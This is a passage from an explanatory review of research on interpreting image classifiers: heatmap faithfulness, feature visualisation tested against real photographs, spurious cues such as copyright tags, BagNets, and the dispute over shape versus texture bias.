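Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps with deconvolution, integrated gradients, two versions of LRP and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients. They divided the average heat where the watermark goes by the average heat over the whole image. For every network, this ratio was around 2 for images with a watermark and around 1 for the same images without it. Across the first two networks, the difference in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in the ratio, while the presence of the watermark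 explained 61% to 70%. An edge detector produced a similar pattern. Heat on the watermark therefore hardly helped to distinguish the network that relied on it from the one that didn't.

The colour encoding also affected the result. When Clark and colleagues stored dark pixels as high numbers and bright pixels as low ones, the networks were about as accurate as before, but the watermark now *lowered* the heat in its area for Gradient SHAP and for LRP with the $\epsilon$ formula. We would expect this from their formulas, since both multiply by pixel values or do something very similar.

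These results may overstate how badly heatmaps fail. Clark and colleagues judged the heatmaps by whether the watermark was informative in training, not by whether it affected the output. The network that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on the test images where watermarks appeared mostly with dogs, so the watermark did affect its decisions, and some heat on it was correct. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may also need to detect them to ignore them. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores, which had made integrated gradients look worse in the randomisation tests, and they didn't test Grad-CAM or occlusion. Still, people usually look for spurious cues by checking for heat on something suspicious, and for the five methods tested, such heat is poor evidence of one.

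### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only a location. Two networks might both recognise apples, one by their red colour and the other by their round outline. Covering the apple in a photograph would lower both scores from 1 to 0, so occlusion would put all the heat on the apple for both. Making the apple blue would lower only the first network's score, but a heatmap doesn't include this test.

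Researchers often guess which property a network used from where the heat falls. Bach and colleagues found that LRP put much of the heat for "sheep" along the animal's border, and concluded that their network used its shape. That is plausible, but a network that ignored the overall outline and used the contrast between pale wool and darker grass at the border could produce the same heatmap.

Scoring each colour channel separately did not reliably show whether a network relied on lightness when Clark and colleagues tested the approach. They used photographs of animals and vehicles, split into hue, lightness and saturation. In one training set they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The network trained on this set relied heavily on lightness, since its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer went with the class. Yet for most heatmap methods the share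 of heat on the lightness channel depended on how bright the test image was, and it hardly differed between this network and those that had no reason to use lightness. Shape and texture have no channels of their own to score, because both consist of differences between neighbouring pixels.

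## Do feature visualisations describe how a network handles real photographs?

A feature visualisation might show which property a unit in the network responds to, such as stripes, fur or a snout, whereas a heatmap shows only a location. This helps only if the unit responds to the same things in real photographs as in the synthetic image, and researchers disagree about how often it does.

### Baseballs or stripes?

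In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Apart from the prior's influence, the search changes a pixel only if the change raises the unit's activation, so optimising for a unit that detects only birds should not produce a branch.

Olah and colleagues show units in GoogLeNet whose synthetic pictures suggest a different feature from the photographs that activate them most. For one unit, the photographs suggest baseballs, but the synthetic picture suggests stripes. For two others, the photographs suggest animal faces and clouds, while the synthetic pictures suggest snouts and a fluffy texture. If the first unit detects stripes rather than baseballs, a striped shirt should activate it and a plain white ball should not.

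The argument weakens as the prior gets stronger. Olah and colleagues accept that a strong prior can bring back misleading correlations, and they treat real photographs as the extreme case.

If optimisation isolates causes, people who have studied a unit's synthetic pictures should be able to predict how the unit responds to photographs, and do so better than people who have studied only other photographs.

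### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on units from many layers of GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1). In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one of those that activate a unit most and one of those that activate it least. Participants had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly, so guessing would be correct half the time.

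Participants saw nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least. The references were synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues in some trials and photographs in others. The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance.

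A second experiment with 23 people gave a larger gap, 72% against 91%. There was no significant difference between people who knew about convolutional networks and people who didn't. It also made little difference whether the units were drawn at random or chosen from those that look especially clear in publications. This partly answers the worry that researchers only publish their best pictures.

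These results show that the synthetic pictures contain useful information about real photographs, since 82% is far above chance. They also seem to refute the idea that synthetic pictures are more informative than photographs, but the test favours photographs. If the reference photographs and one of the two test photographs all show a bird on a branch, a participant can match them without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural test images are appropriate because an explanation should describe how units behave on natural images. That is a fair defence of the task as a test of prediction, but the task does not separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Someone who thinks the baseball unit detects baseballs and someone who thinks it detects stripes would both choose the photograph of a baseball.

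### Covering part of a photograph

Many of the same researchers then designed a task with an intervention. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left it highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If they knew that the unit responded to a dog's eye, for example, they could choose the copy in which the eye was still visible.

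The study used 18 units from nine layers of the same network. It had 50 online workers in each of five conditions, and every worker answered 18 main questions. One group saw nine synthetic reference images, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw five photographs and four synthetic images. A fourth group saw photographs with everything blurred except the patch that affected the unit most. The last group saw no references. Two of the researchers also answered all the questions as experts.

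| Test | No references | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, same number of references | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one reference | not tested | about 64% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 60% | about 67% | 66–67% |

Synthetic pictures helped a little in the new task, but no more than photographs did. Scores with the mixed and blurred references were also 66% or 67%. The two experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online workers. Simple rules that ignore the references did almost as well. Choosing the copy that showed more of the main object gave 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area.

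This is evidence against a special advantage for synthetic pictures, but the task may have been too hard to reveal one. Even the blurred photographs, which directly showed which kind of patch mattered, did not help more than ordinary photographs. People tended to do worse on questions where the two copies differed little in how strongly they activated the unit.

The intervention was also too coarse to show whether the unit responds to baseballs or to stripes. A square that covers a ball also covers its stripes, so both readings of the unit lead to the same choice. The study therefore tested whether the pictures help people find the important place in a photograph, but not whether they help people identify the important property. Testing that would require removing the stripes and leaving the ball, or putting stripes on something else.

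The Fourier method used to make these pictures may also explain part of the weakness, since MACO's pictures helped people more in the study by Fel and colleagues.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Newer and larger networks than GoogLeNet might have units that are easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with two different photographs on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were vision transformers, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and had about 30 people judge each unit.

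People scored about 80% on every network when the references were photographs. They scored lower with synthetic images on all seven networks where the study used them. The study excluded the transformers from this comparison because there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for them. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and synthetic images tended to be less helpful for more accurate networks. This last result could instead be because researchers originally tuned the method for making the images on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the term that makes the images differ from each other for every network, but they could not revisit every setting.

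One network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input. Such changes resemble the noise that appears when the search has no prior, so a network that resists them might produce clearer pictures. Its synthetic pictures helped people considerably more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but less than photographs did.

All these scores come from photographs at the extremes of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested two versions of ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the unit more than about 99 in 100 others do. People's scores fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

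The slightly weaker photographs might activate the unit for a reason that the references did not show. The researchers looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations, but it had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of very strong activations. This doesn't rule out several causes with overlapping activations, such as the cats, foxes and cars that activate one unit in GoogLeNet. In either case, people learned little from the pictures about how the unit responds to photographs outside the extremes, which is where most photographs fall.

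### Do synthetic images activate the same units as photographs?

People might also do badly in these tests because they misread accurate pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by comparing activations inside the network. They reasoned that if a synthetic picture of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

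They used the last layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for one class, so we know which photographs should activate it. They chose ten classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each. They ran these through the network, along with photographs that it classified correctly. At each layer, they compared pairs of images with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of two lists of activations matches. For example, the activations 0, 2, 5, 9 and 1, 3, 4, 20 have a correlation of 1, because both lists rise from left to right. Reversing one list would give −1.

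A raw correlation is hard to interpret, so Geirhos and colleagues put it on a scale between two kinds of photograph pairs:

$$s=\frac{r_{\text{synthetic}}-r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{different}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{different}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{synthetic}}$ is the correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same class. If these were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 respectively, the score would be 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. A synthetic cat scores 1 if it is as similar to a photographed cat as two photographed cats are to each other, and 0 if it is only as similar to a photographed cat as a photograph of another class, such as pizza, would be.

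The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. It rose in the last third, as we would partly expect, because the search had optimised the images for a unit in the last layer. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

Synthetic images look unlike anything in the training data, so an anonymous reviewer asked whether any unfamiliar image would fail. Geirhos and colleagues tried two other collections of photographs, including NINCO, which contains none of the classes that the network had learned. In all but the last few layers, activations were more similar between photographs of the same NINCO class than between synthetic images and photographs of the same ImageNet class. An ordinary change of subject matter is therefore not enough to explain the result. Synthetic images may simply differ from normal photographs much more than NINCO images do.

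### Does a different path make the picture wrong?

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The low similarity supports this, but less decisively than it appears to, because a good picture of a cue could also score low.

The comparison covers all the activations in a layer, more than 800,000 in the largest one. Besides stripes, many photographs of zebras have grass at the bottom, sky at the top and a single large animal near the middle. A synthetic picture of the stripes alone leaves out the rest, so many of its activations will differ from those of a photograph even if the stripes are exactly what the network uses. Activation maximisation also often repeats a correct detail all over the image, which would lower the similarity by activating the right channels in the wrong places.

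Geirhos and colleagues accept that a picture may differ from photographs in low-level features. They expect more agreement in the middle and later layers, where Olah and colleagues describe units that respond to parts of objects and complex concepts. This is reasonable, and low scores are harder to excuse in the middle layers than in the first few. But the units that detect stripes may be a small fraction of a layer, and a correlation over the whole layer could miss their agreement. Photographs of zebras cut out and placed on a plain background would be a useful control. If these also scored close to 0, the low scores would mostly reflect the missing scenery.

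The result does show that synthetic images reach a high activation in the last layer by a largely different route through the network than photographs do. A unit can respond to several combinations of activations in the layers below it, and synthetic images are optimised for the strongest combination, whether or not it occurs in photographs. A synthetic image therefore shows something that *can* activate a unit, but we need other evidence that the same thing activates it in photographs.

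A picture could also pass the test without revealing which cue a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which all the cows stand on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would still pass. Real photographs pass automatically, so photographs of baseballs would pass for a unit that detects stripes. VITAL would have an advantage too, because it makes images by matching the activations of real photographs.

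### What the maximum and minimum leave open

Better methods might produce synthetic images that pass such tests, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what even a perfect search could guarantee. They treat an image as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit as a function $f$ that turns the list into an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect search finds

$$\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\,x_{\max},\,f_{\min},\,f_{\max}),$$

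which consists of the images with the lowest and highest activation, and the two activations themselves. A decoder $D$ is any rule for using this information to predict the unit's activation on every other image. It could be a program or a person's judgement.

One decoder needs no skill. It always predicts the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so it is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder $D$ and every function $f$ of a given type, there is another function $f'$ of the same type with $\Phi(f')=\Phi(f)$ and

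$$\sup_x\,\big|f'(x)-D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big|\ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

The left side is the decoder's largest error on any image. The theorem holds for neural networks in general, networks trained to minimise an error, monotonic functions, and piecewise linear functions such as those that ReLU networks compute.

Two functions of a single input illustrate the proof. One stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then climbs steadily to 1. The other climbs to 1 by 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum at 0 and a maximum at 1, and if the flat parts slope very slightly, they have no others. At an input of 0.5, the first function is at 0 and the second is at 1, so any prediction based only on the extremes is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A related theorem shows that knowing the extremes does not guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether an image's activation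 is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The problem remains for very simple units with more than one input. Let $a$ be the strength of stripes in an image and $b$ the strength of a round outline, each between 0 and 1, and compare two units:

| Image | $a$ | $b$ | $0.9a+0.1b$ | $0.1a+0.9b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Striped shirt | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
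| Plain ball | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A perfect search returns a striped ball as the maximum for both units, and an image with neither property as the minimum. Both units respond to both properties, so the picture is accurate, but it doesn't show that stripes matter nine times as much to one unit and the outline nine times as much to the other. (The proof by Geirhos and colleagues for linear units with two inputs treats a minimum at (0, 0) as enough to determine the unit. This example shows that it is not enough, which if anything strengthens their case.)

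The ambiguity depends on how the search limits the image. Suppose that instead of keeping $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, we limit the length of the input, so that

$$a^2+b^2\le 1.$$

Raising $a$ now means lowering $b$, and the best image for a linear unit is proportional to its weights. The first unit's maximum is at about (0.99, 0.11) and the second's is at about (0.11, 0.99), so the pictures now show the difference between the units. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that penalties can help with linear functions in this way, and real searches use them. But a unit deep in a network is not linear, and its response to a small change in stripes can differ from one image to the next. A picture that shows the balance between stripes and outline for one image may therefore be misleading for others.

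### How much does the worst case matter?

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every unit, but it does not show that misleading units are common in trained networks. For every unit there is another possible unit with the same extremes and very different behaviour in between, but training on photographs may rarely produce it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They leave open how often ordinary training produces such functions, because answering this would require a much better theory of what networks learn.

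The human tests provide some indirect evidence. People scored 82% on GoogLeNet when the test photographs were extreme, and guessing would have scored 50%, so the pictures can't have been completely misleading for most of its units. Geirhos and colleagues see no conflict with their theorem, because a person's way of reading pictures can work for one unit and fail for another with the same extremes. The fall almost to chance with slightly less extreme photographs fits the theorem better, because the extremes do not determine how strongly those photographs activate a unit.

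Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler units are easier to understand, as their theory suggests. For 84 units of Inception V1, they measured how much the gradient changed direction during the search, since a linear unit's gradient would not change at all. People did better on units whose gradient turned less in the first steps (rank correlation −0.36). But a second measure of linearity, based on how far the search strayed from a straight path, had almost no relation to people's scores (0.02). The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it can't be more than that because the two measures disagree.

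The human tests give a reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images, but the theorem does not, because two units can also share the same ten most activating photographs and respond differently to the rest. Adding photographs with medium activations would help with both problems, since they show part of the range that the extremes don't cover.

### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use feature visualisation for exploration, not confirmation. A synthetic picture of stripes is a good reason to suspect that the baseball unit detects stripes. To confirm it, a researcher would measure the unit's activation on photographs of striped shirts and plain balls. The advice is stricter for outside auditors such as regulators, because someone with access to a model can alter its visualisations without changing its behaviour on real images.

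Olah and colleagues are closer to this view than the dispute suggests. They wrote in *Feature Visualization* that the method will never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and recommended combining it with other tools. They also used real photographs to check what their synthetic pictures suggested, as with the unit that responded to dog fur.

Just looking at both photographs and synthetic images may not be enough. In the test with covered photographs, people who saw both did no better than people who saw only one kind. They could not choose new photographs to distinguish between explanations, which is how Olah and colleagues could have tested whether their unit detected baseballs or stripes.

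## Do convolutional networks rely on different cues from classifiers built on SIFT?

The baseball unit may detect balls or only stripes, and the same doubt applies to whole classifiers. Both a convolutional network and an older classifier built on SIFT may correctly name a sheep by relying on its outline, its wool or the grass around it. In 2015, Bach and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier by making heatmaps for both.

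### Heatmaps for Fisher vectors

Bach and colleagues compared two classifiers on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. One was CaffeNet, and the other was a linear classifier that used Fisher vectors, which summarise all the SIFT descriptors in an image. They extended layer-wise relevance propagation from networks to Fisher vectors. Their version divides the score among the entries of the Fisher vector, then divides each entry's share among the descriptors that contributed to it, and finally spreads each descriptor's share evenly over the pixels it covers.

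They checked these maps with a deletion test that replaced descriptors with random ones. The classifier's output fell faster when they used the maps to choose the regions than when they chose regions at random, so the maps reflect what the classifier relies on, at least to some extent.

They also wanted to measure how much each classifier depends on an object's surroundings. PASCAL VOC includes a box around every labelled object, so they compared the average relevance outside the box with the average inside it:

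$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q\in P_{\text{out}}}R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}}R_p}.$$

Here $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are the sets of pixels outside and inside the box, and $R$ is a pixel's relevance. An even heatmap has a ratio of 1. Because the formula compares averages, the ratio can be low even when a lot of the relevance lies outside the box. If the box covers 10,000 of 50,000 pixels and half of the relevance falls inside it, the ratio is 0.25. The boxes also contain some background, especially around a slanted object such as an aeroplane taking off.

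The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier, particularly for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water and sky. It was also high for chairs, sofas, dining tables and potted plants, which tend to appear in rooms. It was low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, presumably because a street doesn't help tell them apart.

Three classes show the differences best. The table gives average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the test photographs for a class. It is 100% if all the photographs that contain the class rank above all those that don't.

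| Class | Fisher vectors | Network | Heat for Fisher vectors | Heat for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool, some grass | Border of the animal |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water below the boat | Boat |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Copyright tag in a corner | Horse |

For sheep, the Fisher vector classifier also gave negative relevance to a human face in the picture. The network's heatmap highlights the border, which is consistent with the network using shape but doesn't establish that it does.

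For boats, the two classifiers had fairly similar scores but very different heatmaps. Bach and colleagues expected the Fisher vector classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water. This can hardly be checked with an ordinary test set, because most of its boats are in the water too.

### The copyright tag

The horse result is the most striking because the two classifiers were almost equally accurate. In the photograph Bach and colleagues examined, nearly all the heat for Fisher vectors was in the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The average heatmap over many horse photographs was also hot in that corner. When they removed the tag from a photograph, the Fisher vector heatmap changed completely, but the network's hardly changed.

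*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by much of the same team, reports how editing images changed the classifiers' output, which heatmaps alone do not show. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" but left the network's virtually unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had recognised correctly changed that classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

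These interventions show that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag as a decision cue, which was clearly spurious. The researchers used the heatmap to choose where to intervene. The average precision of 80.5% did not reveal the problem because the tags were in both the training and test photographs.

The tag was on only about a fifth of the horse photographs, so the classifier must have used other cues for the rest. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its heatmaps by similarity and found four main patterns. Two were centred on the tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. The third was centred on the horse and rider, and the fourth on hurdles and other things found where people ride.

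The same analysis found a spurious cue in their fine-tuned network. The network needs square images, so a program pads the borders of photographs that aren't square. For aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. People had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this, and Bach and colleagues had listed aeroplanes among the classes for which their network used the least context.

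### Were the features responsible for the difference?

Bach and colleagues concluded that Fisher vectors make up for their lack of depth by using context, while a deep network can use the object itself. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the classifiers differed in much more than their features. The Fisher vector classifier was trained on the VOC 2007 training photographs. The network was pretrained on about a million ImageNet photographs before Bach and colleagues fine-tuned it on photographs from VOC 2012. The network also received lower-resolution images, cropped from the edges and centre of each photograph.

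Any of these differences could have kept the network from using the tag. After training on ImageNet, it already had features that respond to animals, so the tag added less information. The tag may also have been rarer on horses in the 2012 photographs. Small letters are harder to detect at low resolution, and Bach and colleagues point out that the same is true of wool. Some of the crops would also have left out a tag in the corner.

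A fairer test would train both classifiers on the same photographs at the same resolution, with tags on the same share of the horse photographs. The network might well use the tag too. Clark and colleagues trained a network on images in which the watermarks were mostly on dogs, and it relied on the watermark.

### BagNets

Later evidence of a different kind suggested that convolutional networks and the older classifiers may have more in common than the comparison by Bach and colleagues implied. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks that cannot use the layout of an image except within small patches.

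They started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. In the resulting BagNets, each value in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. The network computes 2,048 features $\phi(x_p)$ for each patch $x_p$, multiplies them by the weights $w_c$ for class $c$, and averages the results over all $N$ patches:

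$$\ell_c(x)=\frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N}w_c^\top\phi(x_p).$$

An average doesn't depend on the order of the patches, just as a bag of visual words doesn't depend on where the words occur. Brendel and Bethge give the example that an image containing only five loose wheels would get a higher score for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. The main difference from the older method is that training determines the features of each patch. The patches can be about as small as those of SIFT.

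BagNets were surprisingly accurate on ImageNet. Their top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the true class is among the five with the highest scores, was 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet's, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. The best bag-of-features classifiers before deep learning had reached about 75%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports 70.0% for 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Much of the progress on ImageNet could therefore have come from better descriptions of small patches, without any use of an object's overall shape.

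Because the score is a plain average, a BagNet's heatmap shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Some of the highest-scoring patches contained unintended cues. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because many of the photographs show people holding up their catch. For book jackets they showed printed text, so the networks also tended to misclassify T-shirts with writing on them as book jackets.

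The accuracy of BagNets shows that small patches are enough for ImageNet, but other networks may still use more. Brendel and Bethge therefore ran several tests on ordinary networks. When they scrambled photographs with an algorithm that roughly preserves local patterns, the accuracy of VGG-16 fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also blanked out separate parts of an image, one at a time and then all together. For a BagNet, the combined effect equals the sum of the individual effects if the parts are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart.

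It was less true of deeper networks such as ResNet-152, which also coped better with small masks. The scrambling algorithm doesn't work with ResNets, so the researchers could not repeat that test on them. The evidence that an ordinary network works like a bag of local features is therefore good for VGG-16 but weaker for later networks.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether shape or texture determines an object's classification when the two conflict. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one photograph with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories. ResNet-50 classified one of these images, a cat with elephant skin, as an Indian elephant with a probability of 64%.

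The main measure leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

If 20 of a network's answers match the shape, 60 match the texture and 20 match neither, its shape bias is 25%, because the measure leaves out the last 20. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

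Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Its top-five accuracy on the repainted images was 79.0%, compared with 10.0% for a BagNet with 9-pixel patches. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images rather than from convolution itself. Two networks with the same architecture preferred opposite cues, which is another reason to doubt that the type of features explains the results of Bach and colleagues.

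### Removing one property at a time

For several years, many researchers treated texture bias in convolutional networks as established. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the repainted images contain colour and pieces of shape as well as texture, and that the texture fills the background as well as the object. They also point out that people in the earlier study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think of shape.

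Their own experiment removed one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the tiles, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with an edge-preserving bilateral filter and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose a written category name.

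The table shows accuracy as a share of the accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
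| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but nearly three quarters when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The pattern held for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with exceptions including corn, zebras, spider's webs and guacamole, where we would expect texture to matter more.

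Modern training, with longer schedules and more varied alterations of the training images, more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept on the 6 by 6 grid, making it about as robust as the vision transformer. But this training didn't help every architecture, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept less than a quarter of their accuracy.

The comparison between shape and texture is less secure than it appears in the table, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, a filter nearly identical to the one used in the comparison left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. We don't know how much accuracy the networks would have lost if the filter had removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffle removed shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can reduce a property but not eliminate it.

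Shuffling also creates new edges where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, the researchers copied only the borders of the shuffled tiles onto the original photograph. With an 8 by 8 grid, this lowered the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, compared with 7% when the tiles were actually shuffled. The borders alone therefore lowered the score considerably, perhaps partly by interrupting the object's contours, but they cannot explain the whole effect of shuffling.

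### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture and what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture crowded with bottles as a "bottle texture", although each bottle in it has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the outlines of an object's parts as local shape. A network that responds to bottle necks, wherever they are, would therefore show a texture bias in the first experiment and reliance on local shape in the second. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may have reflected local shape.

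This also makes BagNets easier to reconcile with the newer results. The tiles of a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel window fits inside a tile at only 5 positions across and 5 down, so only about 2% of all such windows avoid a border between tiles. Shuffling the tiles would therefore alter nearly every patch that a BagNet with 33-pixel patches uses, even though that network ignores the overall arrangement of an object, so a large loss on this test doesn't show that a network combines distant parts into a shape.

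The experiments also measure different things, namely which cue wins when two conflict and whether a classifier can do without one of them. Suppose a classifier gives a class 3 points for the right texture and 2 for the right shape, and chooses the class with the most points. On an image of a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2. The classifier follows the texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. But if we remove the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other class gets none, so the classifier loses no accuracy.

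Finally, the result of a conflict between cues depends on how much of each the image contains. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, repeated Geirhos and colleagues' test with an ordinary ResNet-50 and changed only the test images. The network's shape bias was 21.4% on the original images. It rose to 66.3% when they replaced the background with white, so that the texture covered only the object, and to 87.7% when they also halved the object's size. Halving the size leaves a quarter of the object's area but half of its outline, so the balance shifts towards shape.

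White backgrounds also make an outline stand out more, so the texture behind the object may not be the only reason for the change. Geirhos and colleagues had already tested texture-filled silhouettes on a white background, and the networks still preferred texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff reply that silhouettes lack the contours inside an object, which their own images kept. The same network can appear to prefer shape or texture depending on the test images, so a measure of shape bias reflects those images as well as the network.

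### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Style transfer needs objects with recognisable shapes and textures, which limits the conflict test to ordinary photographs. Shuffling, smoothing and greyscale conversion work on any image, so Burgert and colleagues also used them to compare fields. They trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and images of the ground from above. Because the collections have different numbers of classes, they rescaled the accuracy $A$:

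$$\frac{A_{\text{altered}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

With ten classes, for example, guessing is correct 10% of the time. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the result is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

On ordinary photographs, shuffling again hurt the networks most, while smoothing or removing colour did little harm. On images taken from above, smoothing did much more harm than on ordinary photographs or medical images, probably because classes such as fields and residential areas consist largely of repeated patterns. Removing colour also hurt the networks notably on these images. On medical images, the networks depended more on colour, which doctors also use when they examine skin or stained tissue.

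Some of this difference comes from training. The main results for photographs are from networks pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and aerial networks were trained from scratch. Networks trained only on the smaller photograph collections were also more sensitive to the loss of colour and texture. Pretraining the aerial networks on ImageNet made them less sensitive to both.

The medical average also combines very different tasks. Smoothing reduced accuracy moderately on tissue samples and blood cells but had little effect on images of the retina or skin. The retina network was only 57.5% accurate to begin with, so its losses are weak evidence of how a good retina classifier would work. Colour could not matter for the chest X-rays, which are greyscale. A spurious cue such as a hospital tag could still matter there, but shuffling the tiles would not reveal it, because shuffling breaks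 up both the tag and the lungs.

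## Can people use visualisations to discover a cue they were not told about?

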